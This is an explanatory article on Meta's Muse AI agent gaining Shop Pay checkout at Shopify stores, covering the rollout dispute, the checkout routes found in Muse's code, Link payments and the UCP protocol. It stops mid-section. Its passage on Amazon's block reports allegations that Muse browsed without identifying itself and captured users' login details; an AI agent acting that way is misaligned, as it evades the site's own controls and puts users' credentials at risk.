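# Shop Pay checkout in Meta's Muse assistant

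## What Muse, Shop Pay and agentic checkout are

Muse is Meta's personal AI agent, software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for a person, such as placing an order, as well as to answer questions. Shop Pay is the checkout service of Shopify, whose software runs millions of online stores. It saves buyers' payment and delivery details so that they do not have to retype them at every store. In September 2026, Shopify's chief executive announced that Muse would be able to check out with Shop Pay on all Shopify stores, so a person could ask for a product in a chat and have Muse place the order.

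Meta has described Muse at some length but has published little about its connection to Shop Pay. Facts about Muse come from Meta and from reporters who spoke to Meta executives. Shopify publishes technical rules describing what any AI agent can do, and applying them to Muse is an inference.

### Muse

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Its launch statement, *Introducing Muse*, gives examples of what Muse does, including sending an email, booking travel, filling out forms and getting a bill lowered. People write to Muse much as they would to a friend, in the Muse app on iOS and Android, on the website muse.ai, or in WhatsApp. Canadians were using it by October, and *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the British launch on 24 November.

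Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a software-based computer in a data centre that has its own storage and programs. This machine holds both the agent and the user's data. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that it includes a web browser in which the user can watch what Muse does. Because the machine runs in Meta's cloud and not on the user's phone, Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. It returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval, for instance before a purchase. Muse can therefore open a store's website and fill in its forms while the user's device is switched off.

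Muse has a free tier and two subscriptions, at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that the subscriptions help cover the computing costs of the heaviest ones. Muse carries no advertising, but Wang said Meta was exploring commerce as another source of revenue, which gives the company a financial reason to care about checkout. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* (2026) notes that an agent costs more to run than a chatbot, that most users will pay nothing, and that few companies have tested merchant commissions as a way to cover the shortfall.

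Meta uses the name Muse for both an AI model and the product built around it. Muse Spark is the model, which produces the text and works out the next step. The product is called Muse and adds a virtual machine, a browser, a memory of the user and connections to other services. Meta released version 1.3 of the model on 2 September, six days before the Muse agent, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in July that Muse Spark was already powering the assistant in the Meta AI app, Meta's older chatbot. Meta also offers the model to outside developers for their own programs.

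A person can talk to Muse Spark without using Muse, but Meta's launch statement names Shop Pay only as an upcoming way to pay in Muse. The statement does not extend Shop Pay to the Meta AI chatbot or to other companies' programs built on the model.

Muse gained users quickly. It ranked first in Apple's App Store on 22 September, ahead of ChatGPT (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, 2026). By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026), and by 9 November the figure had passed 11 million (Ingham, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, 2026). However, an estimate published on 21 October suggested that only 30% of American users were still active after seven days (EconoTimes, *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*, 2026).

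### Who does what in an ordinary online checkout

When someone buys running shoes from a small online shop without using AI, five parties usually take part in the sale, and most shoppers notice only two of them.

The buyer picks the shoes and the size, gives an address, chooses a delivery option and agrees to pay. The merchant, the business that sells the shoes, sets the price, holds the stock, sends the parcel and handles any return.

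Most small merchants rent their shop software from a store platform, such as Shopify, rather than write their own. The platform supplies the product pages, cart and checkout page, and keeps a record of each order. When the buyer enters an address, the platform's software calculates the total from the price, any discount, the delivery charge and tax. This calculation can be complicated. In an engineering article, Shopify compares merchants' rules for combining discounts to the tax code. It also notes that the available payment options can change with the contents of the cart, the buyer and the market.

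The payment processor takes the card details from the checkout page and, through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, asks the buyer's bank to approve the charge. If the bank approves, the platform marks the order as paid and the merchant can ship, though the money reaches the merchant later. If the bank declines, the sale doesn't go through. Merchants choose their processors carefully because processors differ in the countries they cover and in how well they catch fraud.

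The remaining party, the wallet, is optional. A wallet is a service that stores the buyer's cards, and often addresses, and supplies them at checkout once the buyer confirms. Examples include Google Pay and Link, which is run by the payments company Stripe. Meta named Link as the payment method available when Muse launched. A wallet usually holds no money in such a purchase, so the buyer's card is still charged and the processor still needs the bank's approval.

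These are roles, and one company can fill several of them. Shopify runs the store platform, owns the wallet Shop Pay and offers a processing service called Shopify Payments. At many shops, the buyer uses all three but sees Shopify's name at most once. The merchant, not Shopify, is still the seller of the shoes, and placing the order does not by itself make an AI agent the seller.

### What Shop Pay adds

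Without a digital wallet, a buyer at an unfamiliar online store has to type in a name, address and card number, often on a phone. Shop Pay lets a buyer save these details once and reuse them at any other store that accepts it, and in the simplest case the purchase takes a single click.

The Paypers, a payments trade publication, reports that Shopify says this network has more than 250 million shoppers. The figure, from Shopify's spring 2026 product announcements, covers Shop Pay as a whole. It is a fair indication of how many people could use Shop Pay through an agent without first entering their details somewhere new, but not of how many want to.

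In the same announcements, Shopify opened Shop Pay to merchants on any platform. The arrangement with Meta is narrower. *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) describes it as covering stores that run on Shopify's platform. A Shop Pay button on a store built with other software therefore does not show that Muse can use Shop Pay there.

A wallet is useful to a human buyer mainly because it saves typing. An agent can type quickly, so the benefit is instead that the buyer doesn't have to share a card number in a chat and the agent doesn't have to store one. Muse launched with support for Link, which Meta says generates a single-use card number that keeps the real card hidden from the shop. Shop Pay is a second wallet for Muse. It already has many users and is directly tied to the platform the stores run on.

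### Agentic checkout

An ordinary chatbot asked for running shoes under $100 will recommend a few models, with reasons for each, and leave the rest to the buyer. A more helpful assistant adds a link to a shop that stocks the right size. The buyer still has to follow the link to the merchant's website and go through the checkout described above, just as if they had come from a search engine.

In agentic checkout, the AI agent selects the item and size, supplies the address, chooses the delivery option and submits the order for payment. Albu similarly distinguishes handling a purchase directly from only providing information or recommendations. If the buyer submits the order on the merchant's own page, the checkout is an ordinary one, even if the assistant helped with the shopping.

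The buyer can still be involved in an agentic checkout. Kitson (2026), in *Meta's Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*, writes that Muse completes purchases "independently", which is true of the mechanical steps but could mislead readers about who decides to buy. Meta states that Muse checks with the person before buying, and a separate program called Sentinel controls what Muse can send to the internet.

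With any agent, a buyer may also have to step in for a technical reason. Shopify explains that some checkouts can run from start to finish as messages between two computer systems, while others need a human because of a regulation, a merchant's policy or something the agent cannot yet do. In those cases, the agent passes the buyer to the merchant's checkout at the point it had reached, and the buyer may finish the form there. Whether to count that sale as the agent's is partly a judgment call.

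An agent can place an order in two ways. It can operate the shop's website in a browser, reading the page and pressing buttons as a person would. In principle this works on almost any site, but web pages are designed for people, and an agent may misread a price or fail to navigate the page after the shop rearranges it. The agent's software can also exchange structured messages with the store's software, with fixed fields for the item, address and total. This is more reliable, but the store has to support it. Muse has a browser, so it can use the first method. Meta doesn't specify in its launch statement which method a Shop Pay order uses.

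Before Muse, OpenAI offered a similar feature called Instant Checkout, which it later closed. PYMNTS concluded from this that signing up merchants does not bring in shoppers. Three days after Muse's launch, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. What people say about a product they have not tried is weak evidence of how they will use it, and the retail analyst Neil Saunders told CBS News that more shoppers would move to agents like Muse. But Saunders expected people to use them for comparing deals and finding products. An assistant can do both without handling checkout, so Muse's popularity does not yet show how much people want agentic checkout.

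### The Universal Commerce Protocol

Structured messages are useful only if agents and stores agree on their format. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Google introduced on 11 January 2026, sets one for product, checkout and order data. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) names Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart as Google's collaborators, and Shopify describes itself as co-developer. Without a shared standard, connecting five agents to a thousand stores would take five thousand custom connections. With one, each agent and each store does the work once. Shop Pay was included from the start, and Handa and Gupta's demonstration flower shop listed it beside Google Pay as a payment option. A Tech Council steers the standard and reviews proposed changes. Its founding members were Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair, and on 24 April 2026 Universal Commerce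 Protocol (2026) announced that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined. Muse may well use UCP for its Shop Pay orders, but Meta's seat on the council is weak evidence of that, since Amazon joined on the same day and by September was blocking Muse from its retail website.

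## The September 2026 announcement and the rollout

Neither Meta nor Shopify has published when Shop Pay started working in Muse. On launch day, 8 September 2026, Shopify described the feature as available, while Meta described it as "coming soon". The two chief executives announced a partnership on 21 September, and reporters disagreed about whether the feature already worked. Most likely, Muse could search Shopify's products from the first day, but most users could not yet pay with Shop Pay. It is unclear whether they can now.

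### Plans before Muse

Meta was working on checkout inside its own apps by the spring of 2026. At the retail conference Shoptalk that March, it said it was investing in a one-tap checkout button and in AI shopping tools for creators on Instagram and Facebook, according to Retail Brew's *Meta introduces new shopping upgrades under AI model Muse Spark* (2026). That same spring, Shopify said the Universal Commerce Protocol would power checkout in certain Meta services and allow one-tap purchases there, as The Paypers' *Shopify launches Agentic Storefronts across major AI platforms* reports. In June, *Shopify Spring '26 Edition*, from the software agency Digital Suits, listed Meta's ads as one such place, with checkout "coming soon".

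These plans were for a one-tap button that lets a person buy a product they see in an ad. Muse is more complex because it also has to find the product and prepare the order. The companies' spring statements show that they were already planning a checkout connection, but they did not promise Shop Pay in Muse, which Meta had not yet announced.

By then, buyers could already use Shop Pay inside a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot, according to Digital Suits. Shopify calls this direct checkout, where the buyer completes the purchase inside an AI service instead of on the merchant's website. On 11 May, Shopify's *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* (2026) listed ChatGPT, Copilot and Shopify's own Shop app as examples of AI services that could reach merchants' products. They do so through Shopify Catalog, a structured database of products from eligible stores.

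In September, Shopify was adding Meta to a system that other AI services already used, so a basic technical problem with Shop Pay is an unlikely reason for a delay in Muse. The companies would still have had to build and test the connection between them.

### What each company said on 8 September

Meta wrote in its launch statement that "Shop Pay is coming soon as another way to pay". It also promised support for the password manager 1Password in the same sentence, without giving a date for either.

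Link was the payment method that worked on the day of the announcement. Stripe announced that consumers in the United States could connect their Link accounts to Muse and have it buy from businesses across the internet. Because Link can generate a one-time card number, Muse could probably already buy from many Shopify stores by entering that number on the ordinary checkout page. A user's report of buying from a Shopify store through Muse therefore does not prove that Shop Pay works.

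Shopify published its own launch post that day. In *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts*, Purva (2026) reports that the post presents Shop Pay purchases in the Muse app as available, and points out that this conflicts with Meta's wording. RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent* similarly reports that Muse searches Shopify Catalog and supports Shop Pay purchases in the app, so the conflict is unlikely to come from one reporter's misreading.

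According to Purva's summary, Shopify's help page for merchants also described direct checkout on Meta as currently available, but only to customers in the United States. Merchants could already find Meta among the AI services in their Shopify settings, with separate controls for sharing products and allowing direct checkout.

A day after the launch, The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe powered checkout* followed Meta's version and said the Shop Pay integration was planned, without noting a conflict.

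About three hours after Meta's announcement, the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas posted an analysis of Muse's client code, the part that runs on the user's side. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that he found three ways for Muse to check out. It could fill in a merchant's form in a browser, use Link, or use a separate Shopify mode that exchanged structured data with the store. Kaziukėnas thought the Shopify mode was "most likely" Shop Pay running over UCP.

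The finding suggests that Meta had built at least part of the Shopify connection before launch, but it doesn't show that anyone could use it. Kaziukėnas described what the code contained, not a purchase, and software companies often ship the code for a feature while keeping it switched off.

### What the chief executives announced on 21 September

Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, announced the partnership on X thirteen days after the launch. *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes him as saying the partnership was meant "to enable agentic checkout with Shop Pay on all Shopify stores". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also posted about the partnership that day and, in Hutchinson's paraphrase, said it would make finding products and checking out easier in Muse.

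In his post, Lütke named a payment method and a set of stores. Until then, Meta had promised only that Shop Pay would be another way to pay, without saying where. With Zuckerberg's post, the chief executives of both companies had publicly committed to the feature.

The words "to enable" don't make clear when the feature would start, because a company can use them on the day it switches a feature on or months beforehand. Hutchinson took them to refer to the future and wrote that Muse "will be able to" make purchases. So did Albu, who added on 22 September that neither company had disclosed financial terms or a timeline for bringing the feature to all Muse users.

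Other sources treated the feature as live. Holloway (2026) wrote on 23 September, in *Shopify shares jump 8% as Meta's Muse AI agent adds Shop Pay*, that Muse had gained access to Shop Pay checkout. Hasmord's *Your Digital Assistant Can Shop Now* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, said the same day that Muse "can now buy" across Shopify stores.

Neither piece is good evidence of a launch. Shopify's share price would have risen on a credible promise as well as on a working product, and a vendor writing for merchants has little reason to distinguish the two. The reports that put the feature in the future are not independent evidence either, because their writers used the same announcement. But they claim less, and they agree with the only timing Meta had given for Shop Pay.

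### Why the two companies disagreed

One explanation is that product search went live before payment. There is good evidence that search was live. Manic (2026) reports in *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* that a default setting shared eligible Shopify stores' products with Meta on launch day. Kaziukėnas also found that Muse could draw products from Shopify Catalog. Shopify therefore had a working feature to announce on 8 September, even if nobody could yet pay with Shop Pay. But this does not fully explain Shopify's post, which described buying as well as searching.

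The companies may also have meant different things by "available". Shopify was writing mainly for merchants, who would consider a new sales channel available once it appeared as an option in their settings. Meta was writing for people deciding whether to install Muse, who would consider a payment method available only when they could pay with it. Shopify could have finished its side of the connection and called the channel available while Meta kept the payment option switched off.

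The help page fits this explanation less well, since it said that direct checkout was available to *customers* in the United States. The page may have covered all of Meta rather than only Muse, but that would not explain Shopify's launch post, which referred specifically to the Muse app.

Both statements could be true if Meta first turned Shop Pay on for a small group of users. Shopify would then have been describing a feature that some people had, and Meta one that most people did not yet have. The Shopify mode in Muse's code and Albu's phrase "all Muse users" are both consistent with a staged release. But the code would look the same if the feature were off for everyone, and the phrase is a reporter's, not Meta's. Neither company has described a test group or a gradual release of Shop Pay.

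The companies may also have failed to coordinate. Shopify may have prepared its post for a launch that included Shop Pay and not revised it when Meta's plans changed. Nothing in the public record confirms this, but such mistakes are common and could be enough to explain the conflict.

The posts of 21 September suggest that Shop Pay was not generally available from the start. The two chief executives would have had little reason to announce it as a new partnership two weeks later if every American user of Muse could already pay with it. They might have been extending a limited service to more stores, which Lütke's phrase "all Shopify stores" somewhat supports, but Meta did not mention a limited service in its launch statement.

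Meta's statement is better evidence than Shopify's of what users could do on 8 September, because Meta controls which payment methods Muse offers. The best-supported account combines two of the explanations: product search was live, and Shopify used "available" to describe a checkout that it had made ready for merchants but Meta had not yet opened to most users. A small early release remains possible.

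### The latest evidence

Kitson wrote on 1 October that Muse would "soon" be able to complete purchases at Shopify stores. This is the latest dated press report with a direct statement on whether the feature had arrived. It is weaker evidence than its date suggests, because the article credits another publication, Emerce, at the end, so its wording may be older. It also describes no attempt to buy anything.

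Shopify reported its third-quarter results on 3 November. *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (Rijo, 2026) reports that orders from AI searches had grown to 3.3 times their level a year earlier. Shopify described the starting base as small and gave no figure for it. In the results announcement, its president, Harley Finkelstein, spoke of building commerce into "every surface, every agent", referring to the company's strategy rather than to Muse in particular.

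The growth figure provides almost no information about Shop Pay in Muse. It combines orders from different AI services and includes orders that buyers completed on a merchant's website after an AI service sent them there. The quarter ended on 30 September, only nine days after Lütke's post. Even if Meta had enabled Shop Pay in Muse on the day of the post, the new orders would have had little time to affect the quarterly total, which Shopify compares with the whole of the same quarter in 2025.

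Muse's later growth and its November launch in Britain don't settle the question either, because people can open accounts without buying anything, and Muse can launch in a country without supporting every payment method there.

A dated order would be much better evidence if it showed that the buyer approved the purchase in Muse and paid with Shop Pay rather than Link. The merchant's records could help, because Purva reports that Shopify attributes direct-checkout orders to Meta. Shop Pay's current status in Muse is unconfirmed until such an order or a clear statement from Meta appears. Muse users can check whether it offers Shop Pay when they ask it to buy something from a Shopify store.

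### Who should be able to use it

Muse is available in more countries than Shopify's direct checkout. Shopify's help page, as Purva summarised it on 9 September, limited direct checkout on Meta to customers in the United States. Shopify may have extended it to other countries since, but the companies did not promise Shop Pay to Canadian or British users of Muse in their September announcements. Purva's summary also does not specify whether a US customer is defined by delivery address, Muse account location or something else, so it is unclear whether a Canadian could use direct checkout to send a present to a friend in Chicago.

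Meta's launch statement gives no minimum age for using Muse or for buying with it. The statement's phrase "built for everyone" is marketing and doesn't set an age rule. Paying with Shop Pay would also require a payment method saved there, so someone old enough to use Muse might still be unable to buy with it.

Purva and RetailBoss both say that Shopify's launch post refers to purchases in the Muse app, which doesn't rule out the website, WhatsApp, or the AI glasses that Meta says Muse will soon support. The same agent handles requests from all of them, so Shop Pay could in principle work in each. But Meta might require users to connect an account or approve a payment in its own app, and it has not explained how either step would work for Shop Pay.

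Lütke's "all Shopify stores" is broader than what Shopify's documentation describes. The help page sets eligibility conditions for merchants and excludes some products, such as subscriptions. Merchants can also turn off direct checkout while still sharing products with Meta, in which case Purva says shoppers pay on the merchant's website. If those rules apply to Muse's Shop Pay checkout, Muse will be able to recommend some products that users can't buy inside the chat.

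Lütke may have meant that merchants would not have to apply one by one. Shopify's default setting turns on supported AI services, and direct checkout where it applies, so a merchant who does nothing may be included automatically. Muse might also use its browser to pay with Shop Pay on the ordinary checkout pages of stores that do not allow direct checkout. That would bring the feature closer to a literal "all", but neither chief executive says Muse will work this way in the posts as Hutchinson reports them.

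## How Muse finds a product and chooses a way to pay

Suppose someone asks Muse to "find me running shoes under $100". Muse has to find a suitable pair and then choose a way to pay the store that sells it. The choice of shoes limits how Muse can pay, because stores accept different payment methods and some don't allow AI agents at all.

Meta has not published how Muse finds a product or chooses a way to pay. The most detailed account comes from Juozas Kaziukėnas, who inspected Muse's code on launch day. Shopify's documentation explains how a catalog search works for agents in general.

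### Searching Shopify Catalog

Muse can search Shopify Catalog for the shoes, according to reports of Shopify's announcement by RetailBoss and others. How the search works is documented only for agents in general, not for Muse specifically.

The agent sends Shopify a description of what the buyer wants and receives a list of matching products. Price, stock and options such as size and colour each have their own labelled field, so the agent can compare the price with the $100 limit and check that the right size is in stock without interpreting a web page. It can then request more detail on any promising pair.

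According to Shopify's developer guide *Build shopping into your agent*, an agent can do all this before the buyer signs in to anything. If the buyer signs in with Shop, Shopify's account for shoppers, the agent can also use preferences saved there, which could help with a vague request such as "running shoes".

Shopify offers one search across many merchants and another within a single merchant's store. A request that doesn't name a shop requires the wider search. If the user had asked for shoes from a particular Shopify store, searching that store would be enough.

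Shopify ranks the results but lets AI agents sort and filter them, and a company can use separate catalog tools to replace the ranking with its own. Two agents could therefore run the same search and recommend different shoes. The order matters more in a chat than on a web page, because an assistant may mention only a few products and the user may never see the rest.

It is unclear whether Muse keeps Shopify's ranking. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Such a fee could give Meta a reason to favour stores that pay it, though there is no evidence that Muse does this.

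A catalog search finds only the products listed in the catalog. If the best pair under $100 is on sale at a department store that has not listed it, the search will not find it. So "universal" is too generous a description of the catalog, which Kaziukėnas called exact and universal, according to PPC Land. "Exact" is fair, at least when merchants keep their data up to date.

Hutchinson adds that the Shopify partnership will let Muse negotiate prices for its users. A catalog search returns the merchant's set price, so Muse would have to negotiate some other way, perhaps by messaging the merchant.

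### Browsing websites

Muse can also look for shoes by opening websites in its own browser, as a person would. PPC Land paraphrases Kaziukėnas as calling this slow and fragile but possible almost anywhere.

Browsing a store's website is slow because the agent has to load and read one page after another. It may have to close a cookie notice, choose a colour and select a size before the page shows whether the shoes are in stock. Any of these steps can go wrong. A shoe advertised at $95 might cost $110 in the only colour left in the buyer's size, and an agent that read the price too early would recommend a pair over the limit.

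The advantage of a browser is that it can open the department store's page as easily as a Shopify store's, so Muse would ideally try both methods for a user who wants the lowest price anywhere. Kaziukėnas found both in the code, but it is not known whether Muse combines them for a single request.

When Muse was being built, few websites outside a shared catalog offered agents anything better than their ordinary pages. PPC Land reports that in May 2026 the software company Originality.ai scanned more than three million public websites and found Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) files on 26 of them. An agent searching site by site for those files would have found hardly any shops. Shopify Catalog avoids this problem by letting agents search many merchants' products at once.

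Meta expects browsing to stop being the main method. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts that the market would "evolve away from agents attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human". Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, which would define how a consumer's agent deals securely with a business's agent. Li expected uneven adoption because some businesses are wary of giving up their direct relationship with customers. The standard is still in development, so Muse's current purchases do not rely on it.

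### The checkout routes in Muse's code

Once the user has chosen a pair, Muse needs a way to check out. Kaziukėnas found three checkout modes in the code and an option to leave the purchase to the user.

The first is the Shopify mode, which Kaziukėnas thought was "most likely" Shop Pay running over UCP. This isn't certain, because Shopify gives agents more than one way to connect. It recommends that most agents start with Shop MCP, a service it hosts that lets them search, build a cart and accept Shop Pay without their own UCP profile. Code for a Shopify checkout could therefore involve Shop Pay even if Meta hasn't built its own direct UCP connection.

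The difference affects what Meta needs from Shopify. An agent that uses UCP directly needs Shopify's permission to complete a checkout inside the chat. Without it, the buyer has to finish on the merchant's page. Manil Uppal, who works on commerce tools for agents, described UCP access on Shopify as a double opt-in, in which Shopify and then each merchant must approve. Shopify's documentation supports the claim that Shopify must approve. Merchant approval is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since Shopify's default settings enrol many merchants automatically. Meta probably has Shopify's permission, given that the two chief executives announced a partnership.

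Whichever connection Muse uses, the store's software would keep a checkout session, a record of the purchase in progress. Shopify specifies one checkout per merchant for agents that use Shop MCP, so if the user also wanted socks from a different store, the agent would have to create a second checkout.

The second mode uses Link on sites that already work with Stripe. In the third, Muse operates an automated browser and types card details into the merchant's form. This mode works on the most sites but is probably the least reliable, because the form may contain an unfamiliar field or the store may mistake Muse for a fraudster. Brent Peterson, who writes about agentic commerce, commented on Kaziukėnas's post that an agent typing in card details "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years".

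A user can also decline all three, and Muse will then send them to the merchant's website, where they can pay with any method the store accepts. This is a useful fallback for someone who trusts Muse to find a product but not to pay for it.

Kaziukėnas concluded that Muse uses more advanced automation when the merchant's systems support it. If so, Muse would use the Shopify mode at a Shopify store that allows agents to check out, and the browser at a store with no suitable connection. It is less clear what happens when a store supports several modes, or whether users can set a preference. Someone who wants to use Shop Pay can check which payment method Muse proposes before approving the purchase.

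The list of modes dates from 8 September and soon became incomplete. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026) reports that on 22 September, a day after the Shopify announcement, PayPal announced a partnership with Meta to let people check out through Muse at PayPal merchants worldwide.

### Paying with Link

Link, the wallet that worked in Muse from the start, is the best comparison for Shop Pay because Stripe has explained how Link works there. Stripe says Link has more than 300 million users worldwide.

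Once a user has connected a Link account to Muse, the assistant can check out with their preferred saved payment method at any of the more than 1 million businesses that accept Link.

At other businesses, Link issues Muse a single-use virtual card, which the store can process like any other card. Stripe describes the card as "scoped to the approved purchase", so it should not work for any other purchase.

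The virtual card probably explains how two of Kaziukėnas's modes, the browser and Link, fit together. In browser mode, Muse needs a card number to type into the merchant's form, and a single-use number from Link would work. A single purchase could then use the browser to reach the store and Link to pay, though neither Stripe's announcement nor PPC Land's account makes this connection explicitly.

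Stripe says that in either case the user approves the total in the chat and Muse never receives the underlying payment details. Shop Pay has a similar safeguard for agents in general, a credential called a Shop token that stands in for the buyer's payment method.

Shop Pay may not let Muse buy from many more shops, since Link's virtual card should work at many Shopify stores too. But it could make checkout at those stores more reliable by using structured data instead of form-filling. It would also suit people who have their details saved in Shop Pay and don't want to open an account with another wallet.

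Zuckerberg said in October that shopping was Muse's most common use and that the average purchase was over $200. He also said Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week because volumes were higher than anyone expected, though Osmonbekov notes that he did not say by how much. The average is twice the budget for the running shoes, but a few expensive purchases, such as flights, could account for that.

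These figures are good evidence that Link works in Muse at scale, but they are almost no evidence about Shop Pay. Zuckerberg did not break down the purchases by payment method, and in the first week Link was the only wallet Meta had described as available.

### Link's purchase protections

A buyer's choice of wallet may also affect what happens if the shoes arrive damaged. Meta says Muse is the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections, which are free and apply to eligible purchases. The protections it lists are cover for damaged or lost items, cover for price drops, no-fee returns and a return guarantee.

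The amounts are harder to establish. PPC Land found these limits on Link's help page:

| Protection | Limit per claim |
|---|---|
| Damage, loss and theft | £500 |
| No-fee returns | £250 |
| Price protection | £500 |
| Refund guarantee | £1,000 |

Link provides the cover with XCover through Cover Genius Insurance Services, which uses the information the buyer submits to decide whether a claim is eligible.

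The limits are in pounds, although Muse launched only in the United States. The help page also carried a banner stating that the feature was not available in the reader's region. The banner may depend on the reader's location, so it does not show that Americans have no cover. An American policy might have different limits and conditions, so the amounts in pounds cannot simply be converted into dollars.

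The wording also differs, with Meta promising a "return guarantee" and the help page listing a "refund guarantee", which has the highest limit of the four. These may be two names for the same thing. If they are not, a buyer might expect a refund in circumstances that the policy does not cover. An American user would need to check the terms for their own Link account before relying on any of the figures.

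Meta promises protections for purchases made with Link, but neither PPC Land's account of them nor Shopify's guide for agents states that they apply to Shop Pay orders. A company would not usually insure payments made with a competitor's wallet. Until Meta or Shopify says otherwise, it is safer for someone paying with Shop Pay to assume that Link's protections do not apply. Protection for the same purchase could therefore depend on the payment method.

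### When a store refuses the agent

All of this assumes that the store allows Muse to shop there. Amazon began blocking Muse from its retail website on the evening of Sunday 20 September, and *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block that night. Users who sent Muse to shop on the site saw a popup stating that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use.

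If the best running shoes under $100 are on Amazon, Muse can no longer order them there. It can look for the same pair at another store, or the user can buy them on Amazon without Muse. A different wallet would not help, because the block stops Muse before it reaches payment.

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, but Meta declined, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which takes orders on behalf of restaurants. Amazon thinks such services should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part.

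Amazon also said that Meta never told it Muse would access the store, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. It accused Muse of scraping account data and of bypassing the personalised parts of its shopping pages, so that customers see products chosen without regard to their history.

Meta did not respond to requests for comment from Bloomberg, Business Insider or GeekWire. It had already addressed one of the complaints in its launch statement, writing that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because the company keeps them in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

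TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) finds a partial contradiction between the two companies' statements, though both can be true. Amazon objects that Muse captures and stores login details. Meta does store them, on the virtual machine it runs for each user, but says the AI agent cannot read them. That is a meaningful safeguard against the agent leaking a password, but it does not address the objection to another company's system holding the password, or the complaint that Muse does not identify itself.

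There are reasonable arguments for and against Amazon's decision to block Muse. Gruber (2026), in *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant*, points out that a human assistant could buy things on Amazon for an employer, and Amazon would not, and seemingly could not, stop it. But he also thinks it is normal for a company to cut off unauthorised software, and suspects that Meta does the same to protect Instagram and Facebook. The comparison with a human assistant is weakest on scale, because an assistant knows what one household buys, while Meta's software could gather purchasing data from millions of Amazon's customers.

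Amazon also has a financial motive. Herrera (2026) reports in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly 10% of its revenue. A person who searches Amazon for running shoes sees products that sellers have paid to promote. If Muse searches instead, the person may see only the pair it recommends, and those adverts lose much of their value.

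The dispute is also older than Muse. Modern Retail (2025) reported in August that Amazon had added six more AI-related crawlers, programs that collect data from websites, to the list it bars from its site. The restrictions covered bots from Meta and Google, among others. Kaziukėnas, who noticed the change, argued that if AI shopping was the future, Amazon wanted to build it itself. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Muse's behaviour may have given Amazon stronger grounds for a block, but Amazon might well have blocked a more transparent agent too.

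On the day Muse launched, Kaziukėnas predicted that "most website operators will just outright block" agents that browse websites. Amazon did so within two weeks. But its decision doesn't establish what most operators will do, since few stores have as much advertising revenue to protect or as little need of new customers. PPC Land reports that Shopify put warnings to automated visitors in its merchants' sites instead of blocking them entirely, and that it requires agents that buy for people to include a human review.

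A structured connection like Shopify's could remove some of Amazon's objections. Muse would identify itself to the store, and with a suitable design, customers might not have to give Meta their Amazon passwords. The questions of advertising and of who decides which products the customer sees would remain.

Herrera reported on 25 November that Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss connecting Muse to Amazon's store and ending the block. Search results and advertising were two of the main points. People familiar with the talks told him that Amazon was worried about losing advertising revenue, about the quality of the results Muse would show, and about weaker relationships with its customers.

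Amazon's public position had softened by then. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that few customers were buying through outside agents because the experience was "still not great". In November he said Amazon had not ruled out admitting these agents if they offered a "fair exchange of value". Any deal would probably need both chief executives' approval, and it was unclear whether or when the companies would reach one. Both companies declined to comment on the talks.

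## How a Shop Pay order is placed, step by step

Published documents from Shopify and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) describe the steps AI agents in general take to turn a chosen product into a paid order. Meta has not confirmed that Muse follows these steps. The inference that it does rests mainly on the Shopify mode that Kaziukėnas found in Muse's code.

Shopify recommends that agents use Checkout MCP, a set of five operations for creating, reading, updating, completing and cancelling a checkout. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common format AI agents use to call other software. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* also describes a version for agents already working in the buyer's browser, which acts on the checkout page open there. Both versions work on the same kind of checkout session. Muse has its own browser, so it might be able to use either one.

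### Reading the store's profile

A store that supports UCP publishes a machine-readable file, called a profile, at a standard location on its website (`/.well-known/ucp`). The profile lists the addresses where an agent can send requests, along with the features and payment methods the store supports. It also contains public keys, which the agent can use to check that a signed message came from the store.

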